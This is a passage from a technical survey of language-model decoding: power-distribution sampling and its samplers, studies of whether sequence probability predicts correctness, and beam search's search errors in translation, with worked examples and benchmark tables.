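The power distribution therefore maximises expected log-probability plus 1/α times the entropy. Always returning the most probable sequence would maximise the first term alone, while the second term is larger when outputs are more varied. As α grows, the entropy term shrinks towards zero and the power distribution approaches MAP decoding. Temperature sampling maximises the same objective one token at a time.

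### Why a low temperature gives different results

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Six equally probable continuations can follow A, so each complete output that starts with A has probability 0.1. Only one continuation can follow B, so the output that starts with B has probability 0.4.

With α = 2, sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/2 squares the probabilities of the first token. A then has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete outputs instead. The six outputs that start with A have a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, and the one that starts with B has a weight of 0.16, so B has a probability of 0.16/0.22, or 0.73.

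*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why this might help with reasoning. A model asked for 2 + 2 either plans its answer (probability 0.4) and is right 95% of the time, or guesses (probability 0.6) and is right 55% of the time. Plain sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. At α = 4, the power distribution raises this to 86%, but a low temperature raises it only to 74% because it makes the model guess more often.

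The power distribution helps in this example because the guesses are divided between two answers. If guessing led to the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that output would have a probability of 0.54, and the power distribution would lower the chance of a right answer from 44% to 20%. The power distribution gives more weight to reasoning that the model is confident about from start to finish, so it helps only where that reasoning is also more likely to be correct.

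### Sampling by rewriting

Nobody can compute Z_α for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as energy-based decoding does. The algorithm needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, and Z_α cancels out of that ratio.

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far. Keep everything before it and generate the rest again at the same temperature.
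3. Replace the old text y with the new text y′ with probability min(1, [p(y′ | x)^α / p(y | x)^α] × [g(y | y′) / g(y′ | y)]), where g(y′ | y) is the probability of producing y′ by rewriting y from that position. Otherwise keep y.
4. After ten attempts, add another block of 192 tokens and repeat the second and third steps on the longer text. Stop when the text is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

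The fraction with g corrects for proposing rewrites at a low temperature. In the example with A and B, rewriting from the first token proposes A 69% of the time. The formula accepts every change from A to B, but only one in six changes from B to A. In the long run, the text starts with B 73% of the time, as it should.

However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. The number of rewrites needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so ten attempts per block is a practical compromise.

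Karan and Du compared their sampler at α = 4 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The GRPO versions of the same models were trained only on mathematics problems. The table shows two of the three models they tested. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
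| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.38 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, plain sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 16.74 |

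Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and did better on programming. Its 60-point lead on HumanEval with the Phi model is weaker evidence, because GRPO had made that model worse at programming. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, also achieves much of the improvement. On MATH500 with the Qwen model, it gained 19.4 points over plain sampling, while power sampling gained 25.2.

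Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and changed little for other values above 2. Karan and Du take this as a sign that aiming for the single most probable output is not ideal for reasoning, even though more probable answers tend to be better. On average, their sampler generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

### Faster samplers

The rewriting sampler is slow largely because it must decide whether to keep each rewrite before starting the next. In 2026, several teams found ways to do more of the work in parallel.

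Ji and colleagues proved that under the power distribution, the probability of the next token v is proportional to

p(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1})^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ_z p(z | x, y₁…y_{t−1}, v)^α

and z runs over all possible continuations after v. The first factor is temperature sampling. The second looks ahead, and is large when v leads to a few very probable continuations. In the earlier example, ζ is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 for A and 1 for B, which gives the weights 0.06 and 0.16 again.

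Their decoder estimates ζ by sampling eight continuations for each of eight candidates and averaging p(z | …)^(α−1). It works in blocks to save time and corrects for the bias from dividing one estimate by another. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for the rewriting sampler, and scored 75.8%, one point higher. Majority voting over 16 ordinary solutions scored 78.9%, but it scored lower than the new decoder in the other eight tests of base models.

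*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 texts at once and uses weights to decide which to keep, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo.

1. Extend every text by one token at temperature 1/α.
2. Multiply each text's weight by Σ_v p(v | …)^α. This factor is close to 1 when the model was sure of the next token and much smaller when it was not.
3. Every 64 tokens, check whether a few texts hold most of the weight. If they do, replace texts of low weight with copies of those with high weight, and make all the weights equal again.
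4. At the end, draw one text with a probability proportional to its weight.

In the example, about 44 of the 64 texts would start with A and 20 with B. The model spreads its probability over many continuations of A, so the weights of those 44 texts shrink to a sixth, and the decoder returns B with probability 20/(20 + 44/6), or 73%. Azizi and colleagues proved that a temperature of 1/α gives the steadiest weights of any method that doesn't look ahead, because the factor in the second step then doesn't depend on which token the decoder drew.

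With Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 71.5% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the rewriting sampler and 67.0% for returning the most probable of 64 complete samples. It took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the rewriting sampler took 28.3 times as long. Power-SMC also kept much of the variety in the model's answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at least one of its 16 samples was correct for about 98% of the problems, compared with about 90% for the model trained with GRPO.

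Sharpening can harm models trained to reason at length, because it tends to end the reasoning early. Qwen3-4B's score on HumanEval fell from 46.8% to 40.8% at a low temperature. Power-SMC, which raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, scored 50.6%.

Other teams have refined the approach. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* combines parallel texts with short look-aheads. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues, adjusts the number of texts to the difficulty of the problem.

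### Whether the samplers reach their target

In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that none of the three main samplers comes close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. As α increased, the rewriting sampler accepted almost nothing but more probable text, and it got stuck even with 400 rewrites. In the look-ahead method, the terms in the average vary so much that the most probable continuation alone determines the result. In Power-SMC, the effective number of texts, which measures how evenly they share the weight, fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end of one run, the 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings. The probability of Power-SMC's outputs also hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although sampling from the power distribution would produce more probable outputs at the higher value.

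If the samplers are really just searching for probable text, a plain search should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tested one that writes 16 texts at a low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable and copies them to restore the number to 16. They compared it with Power-SMC and with ordinary best-of-N by total or average log-probability. The results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B were as follows:

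| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% | 32.2% |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Best-of-N with periodic selection | 70.0% | 29.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |

On MATH500, periodic selection reproduced nearly all of Power-SMC's advantage over low-temperature sampling, even though it isn't designed to follow the power distribution. On GPQA, it scored below both Power-SMC and low-temperature sampling for all three models in the study, although the gaps are small and the test has only 198 questions.

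Talwar and colleagues then tested whether the power distribution would be worth reaching by training models to match it with the objective derived above. They started from the model at temperature 1/α, so the model had to learn only the effect of looking ahead.

On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model scored higher than every other method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Power-SMC scored 76.9% and 35.8%, and sampling at a low temperature scored 75.4% and 35.1%. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the trained model scored only 43.6% on MATH500, three points below Power-SMC. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed towards outputs so short that Talwar and colleagues report no score.

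The collapse follows from how the power distribution treats rare short outputs. If N good answers are equally probable and a blank answer has probability ε, the blank outweighs all the good answers together when

ε > N^(−(1 − 1/α)).

A 100-token answer with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 83 million versions, as estimated earlier. If the model leaves one answer in a million blank, a perfect sampler from the power distribution at α = 4 would return a blank 36% of the time. The practical samplers avoid such outputs because they fail to converge, much as beam search avoided empty translations because it failed to find them. Instruction tuning helps because it makes the model much less likely to stop too early.

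The training experiment is also an imperfect test of the target. Its loss is the KL divergence from the power distribution minus log Z_α, and Z_α is unknown, so comparing losses shows which of two models is closer to the target but not how close either is. This form of KL divergence also penalizes a model little for missing parts of the target, which may have made the collapse worse.

### More correct samples but worse votes

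Majority voting pools all the solutions that reach the same answer, but the power distribution sharpens each solution separately, which can change which answer wins the vote. Suppose two solutions with probabilities of 25% and 15% reach the right answer, one with 30% reaches a wrong answer, and 30 others with 1% each reach 30 different wrong answers. The right answer leads by 40% to 30%. At α = 2, its share rises to 48%, but the share of the main wrong answer rises to 51%. A single sample is then more likely to be correct than before, but a majority vote over many samples is likely to be wrong.

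In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this pattern using three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and physics problems. For each problem, they drew eight ordinary samples and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each sample by p(y | x)³. This weighting makes ordinary samples approximate the power distribution at α = 4. In one representative setting, it raised the average share of the vote going to correct samples from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading the top wrong answer by an average of 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2.

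The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine settings. With a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that the same α has very different effects on different problems. A solution gets about 20 times the weight of another if its log-probability is higher by 1, and about 3 million times the weight if it is higher by 5.

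With factors that large, one of the eight samples will often decide the vote alone. The experiment may be a better test of picking the most probable of eight ordinary samples than of voting over eight real draws from the power distribution. In the Nemotron case, the weighted vote did worse than a single ordinary sample, which scored 21.5%. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with repeated runs of Power-SMC, and the two chose the same answer for 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But that vote used the final texts of a Power-SMC run, not ordinary samples, and the questions were easy for the model, which answered 91% of them correctly.

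Their remedy weights samples by their rank in probability and gives no extra weight for being in about the top quarter. It beat an equal vote in five of the nine settings, tied in one, and lost by at most 1.0 point in the other three. A user who wants to vote can also use plain samples, and the finding doesn't affect someone who needs only one answer.

### Better samplers for the same target

The best reply to Talwar and colleagues comes from work that keeps the power distribution as the target and improves the sampler. If the power distribution were irrelevant to the gains, a sampler that follows it more closely should have no particular advantage.

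Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper shares the main title *Reasoning with Sampling* with Karan and Du's, change only where the rewrites begin. A solution usually depends on a few decisions, such as which method of proof to use, and a random position tends to fall in the details that follow. Their sampler is more likely to start a rewrite where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just risen. The acceptance formula corrects for this, so the target distribution stays the same.

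In a check of the MATH500 rewrites, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 19.6% of the new starting points as being at real decisions, compared with 5.6% of the random ones. Accuracy was higher in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results, though by less than a point in half of them. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 73.1% to 79.0%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) uses entropy in a similar way and reports sampling up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler.

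Zhou and colleagues also compared their sampler with best-of-N, using the same number of tokens for each and choosing the best-of-N answer with the highest average log-probability. Their sampler did better in all six tests when best-of-N used plain samples, and in five of six when it used low-temperature samples. With Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, choosing among several low-temperature answers this way scored 74.4%, lower than the 77.6% from taking a single one. Their sampler scored 80.1%. Preferring finished answers with a higher average log-probability therefore can't explain the gain.

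This evidence is incomplete because Zhou and colleagues did not test periodic selection, which came much closer to Power-SMC on MATH500 than ordinary best-of-N did. Their sampler also found outputs with higher probability than the original sampler did, so it may have done better because it searched more effectively.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found a flaw in the original implementation that also affects convergence. Once a text had ended, later rewrites could not exceed its current length, so it could become shorter but never longer again. Their version lets every rewrite run to the full permitted length. It also runs several samplers at different values of α and lets them exchange texts, so that the one with the highest α can use texts found by those with a low α, which explore more. The paper reports higher accuracy than single samplers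 and reinforcement learning in nearly all settings.

Their correction removes an error in the sampler, but the target distribution is still biased toward short outputs. In the small example they use to demonstrate the correction, a model stops with probability 1/2 at each step and can write at most two tokens. At α = 2, the corrected sampler converges to the power distribution, under which the output is empty two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under the model itself.

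## When a more probable output is a better one

Power sampling and best-of-N by sequence probability can improve a model's answers only if more probable answers tend to be better. In June 2026, Zenn and Geiping tested whether they are, using eight decoding methods, six benchmarks and 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and half were base models while the other half were posttrained (instruction-tuned) versions. The results depended heavily on which outputs they compared.

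### Four comparisons

In an invented example that shows the difference, a model attempts three maths problems. Each table cell gives the log-probability of the model's answer and whether the answer was right.

| Decoder | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem | Average log-probability | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | −12, right | −30, right | −60, wrong | −34 | 2 of 3 |
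| Temperature 0.25, first draw | −10, right | −25, wrong | −55, wrong | −30 | 1 of 3 |
| Temperature 0.25, second draw | −11, right | −28, right | −54, wrong | −31 | 2 of 3 |
| Best-of-N by sequence probability | −8, right | −22, wrong | −45, wrong | −25 | 1 of 3 |

- Across prompts, probability predicts correctness. In every row, the right answers are more probable than the wrong ones, because the model is surer of itself on easier problems.
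- Across settings of one method, it doesn't. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.25 makes the answers more probable, but accuracy falls from two thirds to an average of one half.
- Across methods, it doesn't either. Best-of-N finds more probable answers than sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and fewer of them are right.
- Across answers to one prompt, probability misleads. Of the two answers to the medium problem at a temperature of 0.25, the more probable one is wrong.

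Only the last comparison bears directly on choosing an output, because a decoder chooses among outputs for a fixed prompt. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If the model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. They would help a user decide which answers to check, but they are useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

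For the power distribution, the link is exact. Let c(y) be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the expected accuracy on a prompt is A(α) = Σ_y p(y | x)^α c(y) / Σ_y p(y | x)^α. Differentiating with respect to α gives

dA/dα = Cov(c(y), log p(y | x)),

where the covariance is over answers to that prompt, drawn from the power distribution. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy on a prompt exactly when right answers to it have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones.

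### What the experiments found

Across prompts, more probable answers were often more accurate. For each combination of model, benchmark and decoder, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten groups of equal size, then correlated the groups' average log-probability with their accuracy. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect for Qwen3-8B-Base. It was weaker but mostly positive for programming and for science, medical and general-knowledge questions. The decoder made little difference, and neither did using the average log-probability per token instead of the total, at least when they correlated ranks.

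A high correlation between group averages can exaggerate how useful probability is. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 55% in the least probable group to 64% in the most probable, the correlation could be close to 1, even though probability would hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

The comparisons between decoders were less encouraging, because changing a decoder's settings could nearly always make its answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25 on all the benchmarks, even at its best setting. The power samplers reliably found more probable answers, but these were not always more accurate, and top-k, top-p and similar methods often produced less probable answers that were more accurate. Beam search did poorly, but this is weak evidence about the mode, because the version tested normalises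 for length and used a beam width of at most 3.

In the abstract on the conference website, Zenn and Geiping write that power sampling often produces answers that are both more probable and more correct than those from low-temperature sampling. The full paper is less favourable to power sampling, since this pattern is strongest on MATH500 and much less consistent elsewhere.

The most important comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Zenn and Geiping used 32 answers to each prompt, drawn at a temperature of 0.25, and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness for each prompt separately. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero. The average was positive only on MATH500, which fits the large gains that power sampling has shown on that benchmark.

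The test could have missed a weak relation. At a temperature of 0.25, improbable answers are rarely sampled, so the answers vary less in probability and a correlation is harder to detect. With 32 answers per prompt, chance also often produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so the spread in correlations across prompts doesn't prove that probability is misleading on some prompts and helpful on others.

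The voting results are consistent with the correlations. On three benchmarks, a plain majority vote over low-temperature samples from the Qwen3 models usually beat a vote weighted by sequence probability. When the samples came from a power sampler, neither kind of vote was consistently better.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a small benefit from weighting. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with 30 answers per question. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the right answer had the higher length-normalised probability 59.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct was a better guide, favouring the right answer in 62.3% of pairs.

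In their weighted vote, an answer with confidence c has a weight proportional to exp(c/T). As T falls, the vote goes from nearly equal weights to being decided by the most confident answer. With length-normalised probability as the confidence and T tuned on held-out questions, the weighted vote was about 1% more accurate, in relative terms, than an unweighted vote over five or ten answers. The tuning probably explains part of the disagreement with Zenn and Geiping, since it lets the vote use a weak signal without one sample dominating. The models were also larger, and two of the four benchmarks were mathematical.

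Sequence probability may also obscure a signal of correctness that is stronger in some parts of an answer than in others. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's confidence best separates right from wrong solutions near the end. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that right solutions to hard problems tend to begin with lower confidence than wrong ones and end with relatively higher confidence. In some settings, the right solutions had lower confidence overall. A product of token probabilities penalises low confidence at the start as heavily as at the end, so it could count against a solution that begins by weighing up different approaches.

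### How many good answers the task allows

Results vary between benchmarks and tasks partly because the number of acceptable outputs varies. The most probable output worked well in grammar correction and badly in translation, and Stahlberg and colleagues looked for the same pattern among individual sentences. They took sentences that several people had translated or corrected, and measured the average number of edits between versions, divided by the average length. For example, two ten-word versions that are four edits apart score 0.4.

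Even among sentences of similar length, greedy search missed the mode more often when this score was high. The model also spread its probability more widely when the score was high. The rank correlation between the score and the total probability of the 100 best outputs was −0.53 in English–German translation, and −0.23 and −0.51 on two grammar test sets. This is good evidence that a model spreads its probability more thinly where people disagree about the wording. It is only indirect evidence about quality, because the study did not test whether the mode was a worse output when the score was high.

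Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared decoding methods on a wider range of tasks. The table below gives average human ratings on an eight-point scale for summaries and dialogue. For stories, which a small version of GPT-2 generated, it gives the share of outputs that ended in a repeated phrase.

| Task and measure | Beam search, width 5 | Top-k sampling | Plain sampling |
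|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, BLEU | 41.0 | 27.6 | 17.4 |
| News summaries, human rating | 5.24 | 4.28 | 1.83 |
| Dialogue, human rating | 4.50 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| Stories, share that were repetitive | 92.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Beam search has its largest advantage when the input largely determines the content of the output. The advantage is smaller in dialogue, which leaves more freedom, and it reverses in stories. Among individual outputs, more probable translations and summaries were also usually better, while for stories the relation was almost the opposite. Wiher and colleagues note that they did not observe the most probable outputs, so their translation results don't conflict with the finding that the most probable translation can be empty.

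### How accurate the model already is

Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation between probability and correctness across prompts tended to be higher where accuracy was higher. Over all combinations of benchmark, model and decoder, this correlation itself correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for posttrained ones. These figures are less certain than the number of combinations suggests, because there were only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark cluster together.

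The same trend appeared among answers to one prompt, although it was noisy. When more of the 32 answers were right, probability tended to be a better guide to which ones were right. This is likely because a model that usually solves a problem has learned a reliable way to do so, and its mistakes are scattered and individually improbable. If the model has instead learned a common misconception, its most probable answer is the mistake. Probability is therefore least helpful when few of the answers are right, which is when a user most needs help choosing.

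Training experiments suggest a similar condition. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning without known answers, where the reward comes from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its samples. One of the rewards they analysed is the sequence probability itself. They showed that this kind of training sharpens the model's initial distribution, so it helps when confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. With every method they tried, performance rose at first and later collapsed, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model.

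However, He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised sets of problems could avoid collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Zenn and Geiping tried a simpler version, fine-tuning Qwen3 base models on the models' own high-probability answers. This often improved results on MATH500 but had mixed effects on the other benchmarks.

### What the model learned to predict

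Probability can also fail because users want something the model was not trained to predict. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) bases a taxonomy on this mismatch, sorting decoders by the assumed relationship between probability and utility.

| Assumption | What the decoder does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probable outputs are good | Favours probable text | Greedy search, beam search, top-k and top-p sampling |
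| Probable outputs are good apart from some known faults | Forbids or penalises the faults | Repetition penalties, beam search with constraints |
| Probability misses something that a second model can estimate early | Adds an estimate of the final utility to the log-probability | Beam search with a value function |
| What probability misses is hard to estimate early | Simulates continuations before choosing | Monte Carlo tree search |
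| A better prompt would make probable outputs good | Changes the prompt | Worked examples, requests to reason step by step |

Along with the taxonomy, Josifoski and colleagues give three causes of mismatch between probability and utility. The first is imperfect training, since data are finite and the loss is only a stand-in for utility. The second is that the inputs may differ from the training data. The third, which they call utility drift, is that people may use the model for a purpose its developers did not train it for.

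They tested tasks with different combinations of these causes. One task was to extract facts from text and write them in a fixed format, with training and test data from the same source. Most outputs were exactly right and about as probable as the correct answer, so searching for probable text was enough. In another task, GPT-2 had to continue texts without being toxic, and the correlation between probability and utility was between −0.10 and 0.10, depending on the decoder. This is unsurprising, since GPT-2 had learned to predict web pages, not to avoid toxic text.

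In translation, the correlation was −0.56 with beam search and −0.52 with greedy search. These results seem to contradict Wiher and colleagues, but the two studies cover different ranges of outputs. Wiher and colleagues included plain samples, many of them both improbable and bad, while these correlations cover only outputs that a decoder chose for their high probability. The correlations are also calculated across translations of different sentences, so they don't show that the less probable translation of a given sentence is better.

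Josifoski and colleagues came closer to that question by ranking the five best candidates from beam search for each input. In translation and fact extraction, ranking by probability worked well mainly where the chosen output was already good, and Zenn and Geiping later found much the same for reasoning. For a model that had to design insoluble proteins, the more probable candidates were generally worse.

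The evidence for the last row of the table is weaker. On questions about sport, asking a 530-billion-parameter model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 83%, from 57.3% with worked examples alone and 38.9% with neither. The outputs also became more probable. But the correlation between probability and correctness was only 0.11, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the other two prompts, so the better prompt mostly made the model answer correctly more often and hardly made probability a better guide to which answers were correct.

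Further training can have a larger effect on the relation between probability and quality. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as a required format, the base models Zenn and Geiping tested had a negative, often large, correlation across prompts, while the posttrained models had a small positive one. A base model may give high probability to continuations that ignore the instruction. On the other benchmarks, posttrained models also had mostly positive correlations, and base models varied more.

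However, larger size and instruction tuning do not always make probability a much better guide to the right answer. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions. They turned each option into a statement and checked whether the true statement had the lowest perplexity, without showing the model the question. Accuracy on this test rose slowly with size and hardly changed with instruction tuning. When they asked the models the questions directly, accuracy rose steeply with size, and instruction tuning helped. Direct questions gave much higher accuracy than perplexity for large models, but often lower accuracy for small ones.

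In a control experiment, scoring the options after the original question produced the same steep rise. The improvement was therefore in the probabilities of answers given a question, not in the model's general tendency to assign true sentences higher probability than false ones. This is mildly encouraging for decoders, which always work from a prompt. But choosing among a few listed options is easier than ranking long answers, and Bondielli and colleagues note that differences in wording could still affect their perplexity scores.

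### A trade-off after preference training

An earlier result seems to imply that probability and quality must conflict in models trained on human preferences. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) starts from the formula for the optimum of preference training, log q*(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, where p is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and β and Z are constants. Over a large batch of samples from q*, the average of log q*(y) approaches −H(q*), where H is the entropy. The average of log p(y) plus the average of r(y)/β therefore approaches the constant log Z − H(q*).

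If one large batch has an average log-probability 1 higher than another, its average reward must be about β lower. Tan and colleagues tested this prediction on a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful, using 1,000 prompts and 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across batches, but the rank correlation between log-probability and reward across individual answers was 0.38, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

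The trade-off is between an answer's log-probability under the model before preference training and its quality, measured by the reward model used in training. It therefore doesn't show that the trained model's own more probable answers are worse. The proof also covers only batches from one distribution, and changing the temperature changes the distribution and therefore the constant. The strong correlation across decoders is thus mainly an empirical finding, based on 25 settings of one model. The positive figure of 0.38 combines answers to different prompts, so it is no guide to choosing among answers to the same prompt.

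### What nobody has tested

The largest gap concerns long reasoning. Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens because the power samplers need so much computation. In the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which writes out long reasoning before the answer, many outputs reached the limit without giving an answer, so they left this mode out of the main tests. Current models often reason for far longer, and it is unknown whether the probability of such a long text is related to its final answer.

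None of these studies covers the largest current models. Bondielli and colleagues tested much larger models than Zenn and Geiping did, but excluded reasoning models, proprietary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. If the link with accuracy continues to hold, probability should be a better guide in stronger models, at least on problems they usually solve. Open-ended writing needs separate testing because Zenn and Geiping's benchmarks all have checkable answers and Wiher and colleagues' results for stories come from GPT-2.

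## Whether the gains come from the objective or from the search

Many decoders that beat beam search differ from it in both objective and search. When Freitag and colleagues tried MBR decoding, for example, they replaced log-probability with expected utility, but they also replaced a beam of 4 candidates with 1,000 samples. We can't tell from their main comparison how much each change contributed. Critics of MAP decoding tend to credit the objective, and a few controlled experiments let us test that claim.

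### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes only the score used to choose among a fixed set of candidates, and separately improves the search while keeping the score fixed. If the gains come from the objective, a better score should help even with the same candidates, while a search that finds outputs with higher log-probability should help little or do harm.

Invented quality scores for a translation system show why a single comparison isn't enough:

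| Candidates | Chosen by log-probability | Chosen by a quality metric |
|---|---|---|
| From beam search | 60 | 63 |
| From sampling | 58 | 70 |

Most of the 10-point gain, from 60 to 70, requires both the metric and sampling. The metric adds only 3 points when the candidates come from beam search and resemble one another, and sampling without the metric loses 2 points.

The choice of pool also affects what the test can show. Empty translations are so rare among plain samples that a pool of 200 will seldom contain one. Choosing the most probable of 200 samples is therefore much less likely to return an empty translation than finding the mode, so a good result would not show that MAP decoding works well.

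Reward-guided decoders use value functions to predict the quality of the finished output. These functions give the decoder a new objective and also let it look beyond the next token, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a gain came from the objective or the search. The same is true of power sampling, since a simple search for probable text came within a point of Power-SMC's accuracy on MATH500.

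### Search errors that act like an objective

When beam search misses the most probable output, its errors are systematic, so they do more than add noise. It discards outputs that begin with a very improbable token, much as if its objective included Meister and colleagues' penalty.

Any deterministic decoder perfectly maximises some objective, such as one that gives a large bonus to whatever the decoder returns. So whether beam search succeeds through lucky errors or through an implicit objective is partly a matter of description. Experiments can still show whether getting closer to the maximum of the stated objective improves the text.

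*Digging Errors in NMT* measures how much beam search's errors help. It extends exact search to find the ten most probable translations of a sentence, and compares them with the ten that beam search finds. It scores each list with COMET, giving more weight to translations near the top. A score of 0 means average translations, and 100 means very good ones. For a standard Chinese–English model, the exact list scored −74.7 and the beam search list 19.5. The gap was between 77 and 103 points for every model size tested.

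The benefit of beam search came entirely from which translations made the list, not from how they were ranked. On a separate measure of ordering, where a random order would score about 80, the exact list scored 81.4 and the beam search list 80.8. Among plain samples, however, probability ordered translations clearly better than chance, so the result of testing probability as a score can depend on where the candidates came from.

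### Looking further ahead for the same objective

Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, improved the search while keeping log-probability as the objective. Their lookahead beam search keeps the k partial outputs with the highest value of

log p(y₁…y_t | x) + max log p(y_{t+1}…y_{t+d} | x, y₁…y_t),

where the maximum is over all possible choices of the next d tokens. A depth of d = 0 is ordinary beam search, and a depth equal to the maximum output length is exact search. The second term works like a value function that predicts only log-probability, so it isolates the effect of looking ahead.

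In the earlier example, greedy search chose A and missed the more probable text starting with B. One step of lookahead would compare 0.12 for A with 0.36 for B and choose B.

On the first 100 sentences of an English–German test set, the BLEU scores were as follows:

| Beam width | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
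| 20 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 23.0 |

Exact search scored 6.0 on the same sentences. Removing some search errors with a width of 5 therefore raised the score by about half a point, but removing all of them lowered it by almost 17. The pattern was similar for English–French, where a depth of 2 was best overall and exact search scored 2.2.

Looking ahead brings small gains and is slow. On the full test sets, where computation limited Jinnai and colleagues to one step, the change in BLEU ranged from −0.1 to +0.4. At a width of 5, one step raised the average time per sentence from 2 seconds to 23, and three steps raised it to 103.

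Wider beams produced shorter outputs, with a correlation of −0.92 between beam width and length, but length was only weakly correlated with search depth (0.12). This is probably because three steps of lookahead can correct a poor choice of word, but the first few tokens of a good translation are still more probable than the empty output. So some of beam search's errors make translations worse, while others keep it from choosing outputs that are more probable but too short.

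These results support the claim about the objective, at least for translation models whose most probable outputs are bad. They support it most clearly when combined with Meister and colleagues' experiment, in which equally exact search produced good translations once the objective included a penalty.

### Different scores for one pool of translations

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, came close to the first part of the fair test. They generated up to 200 candidates per sentence and chose among them in four ways:

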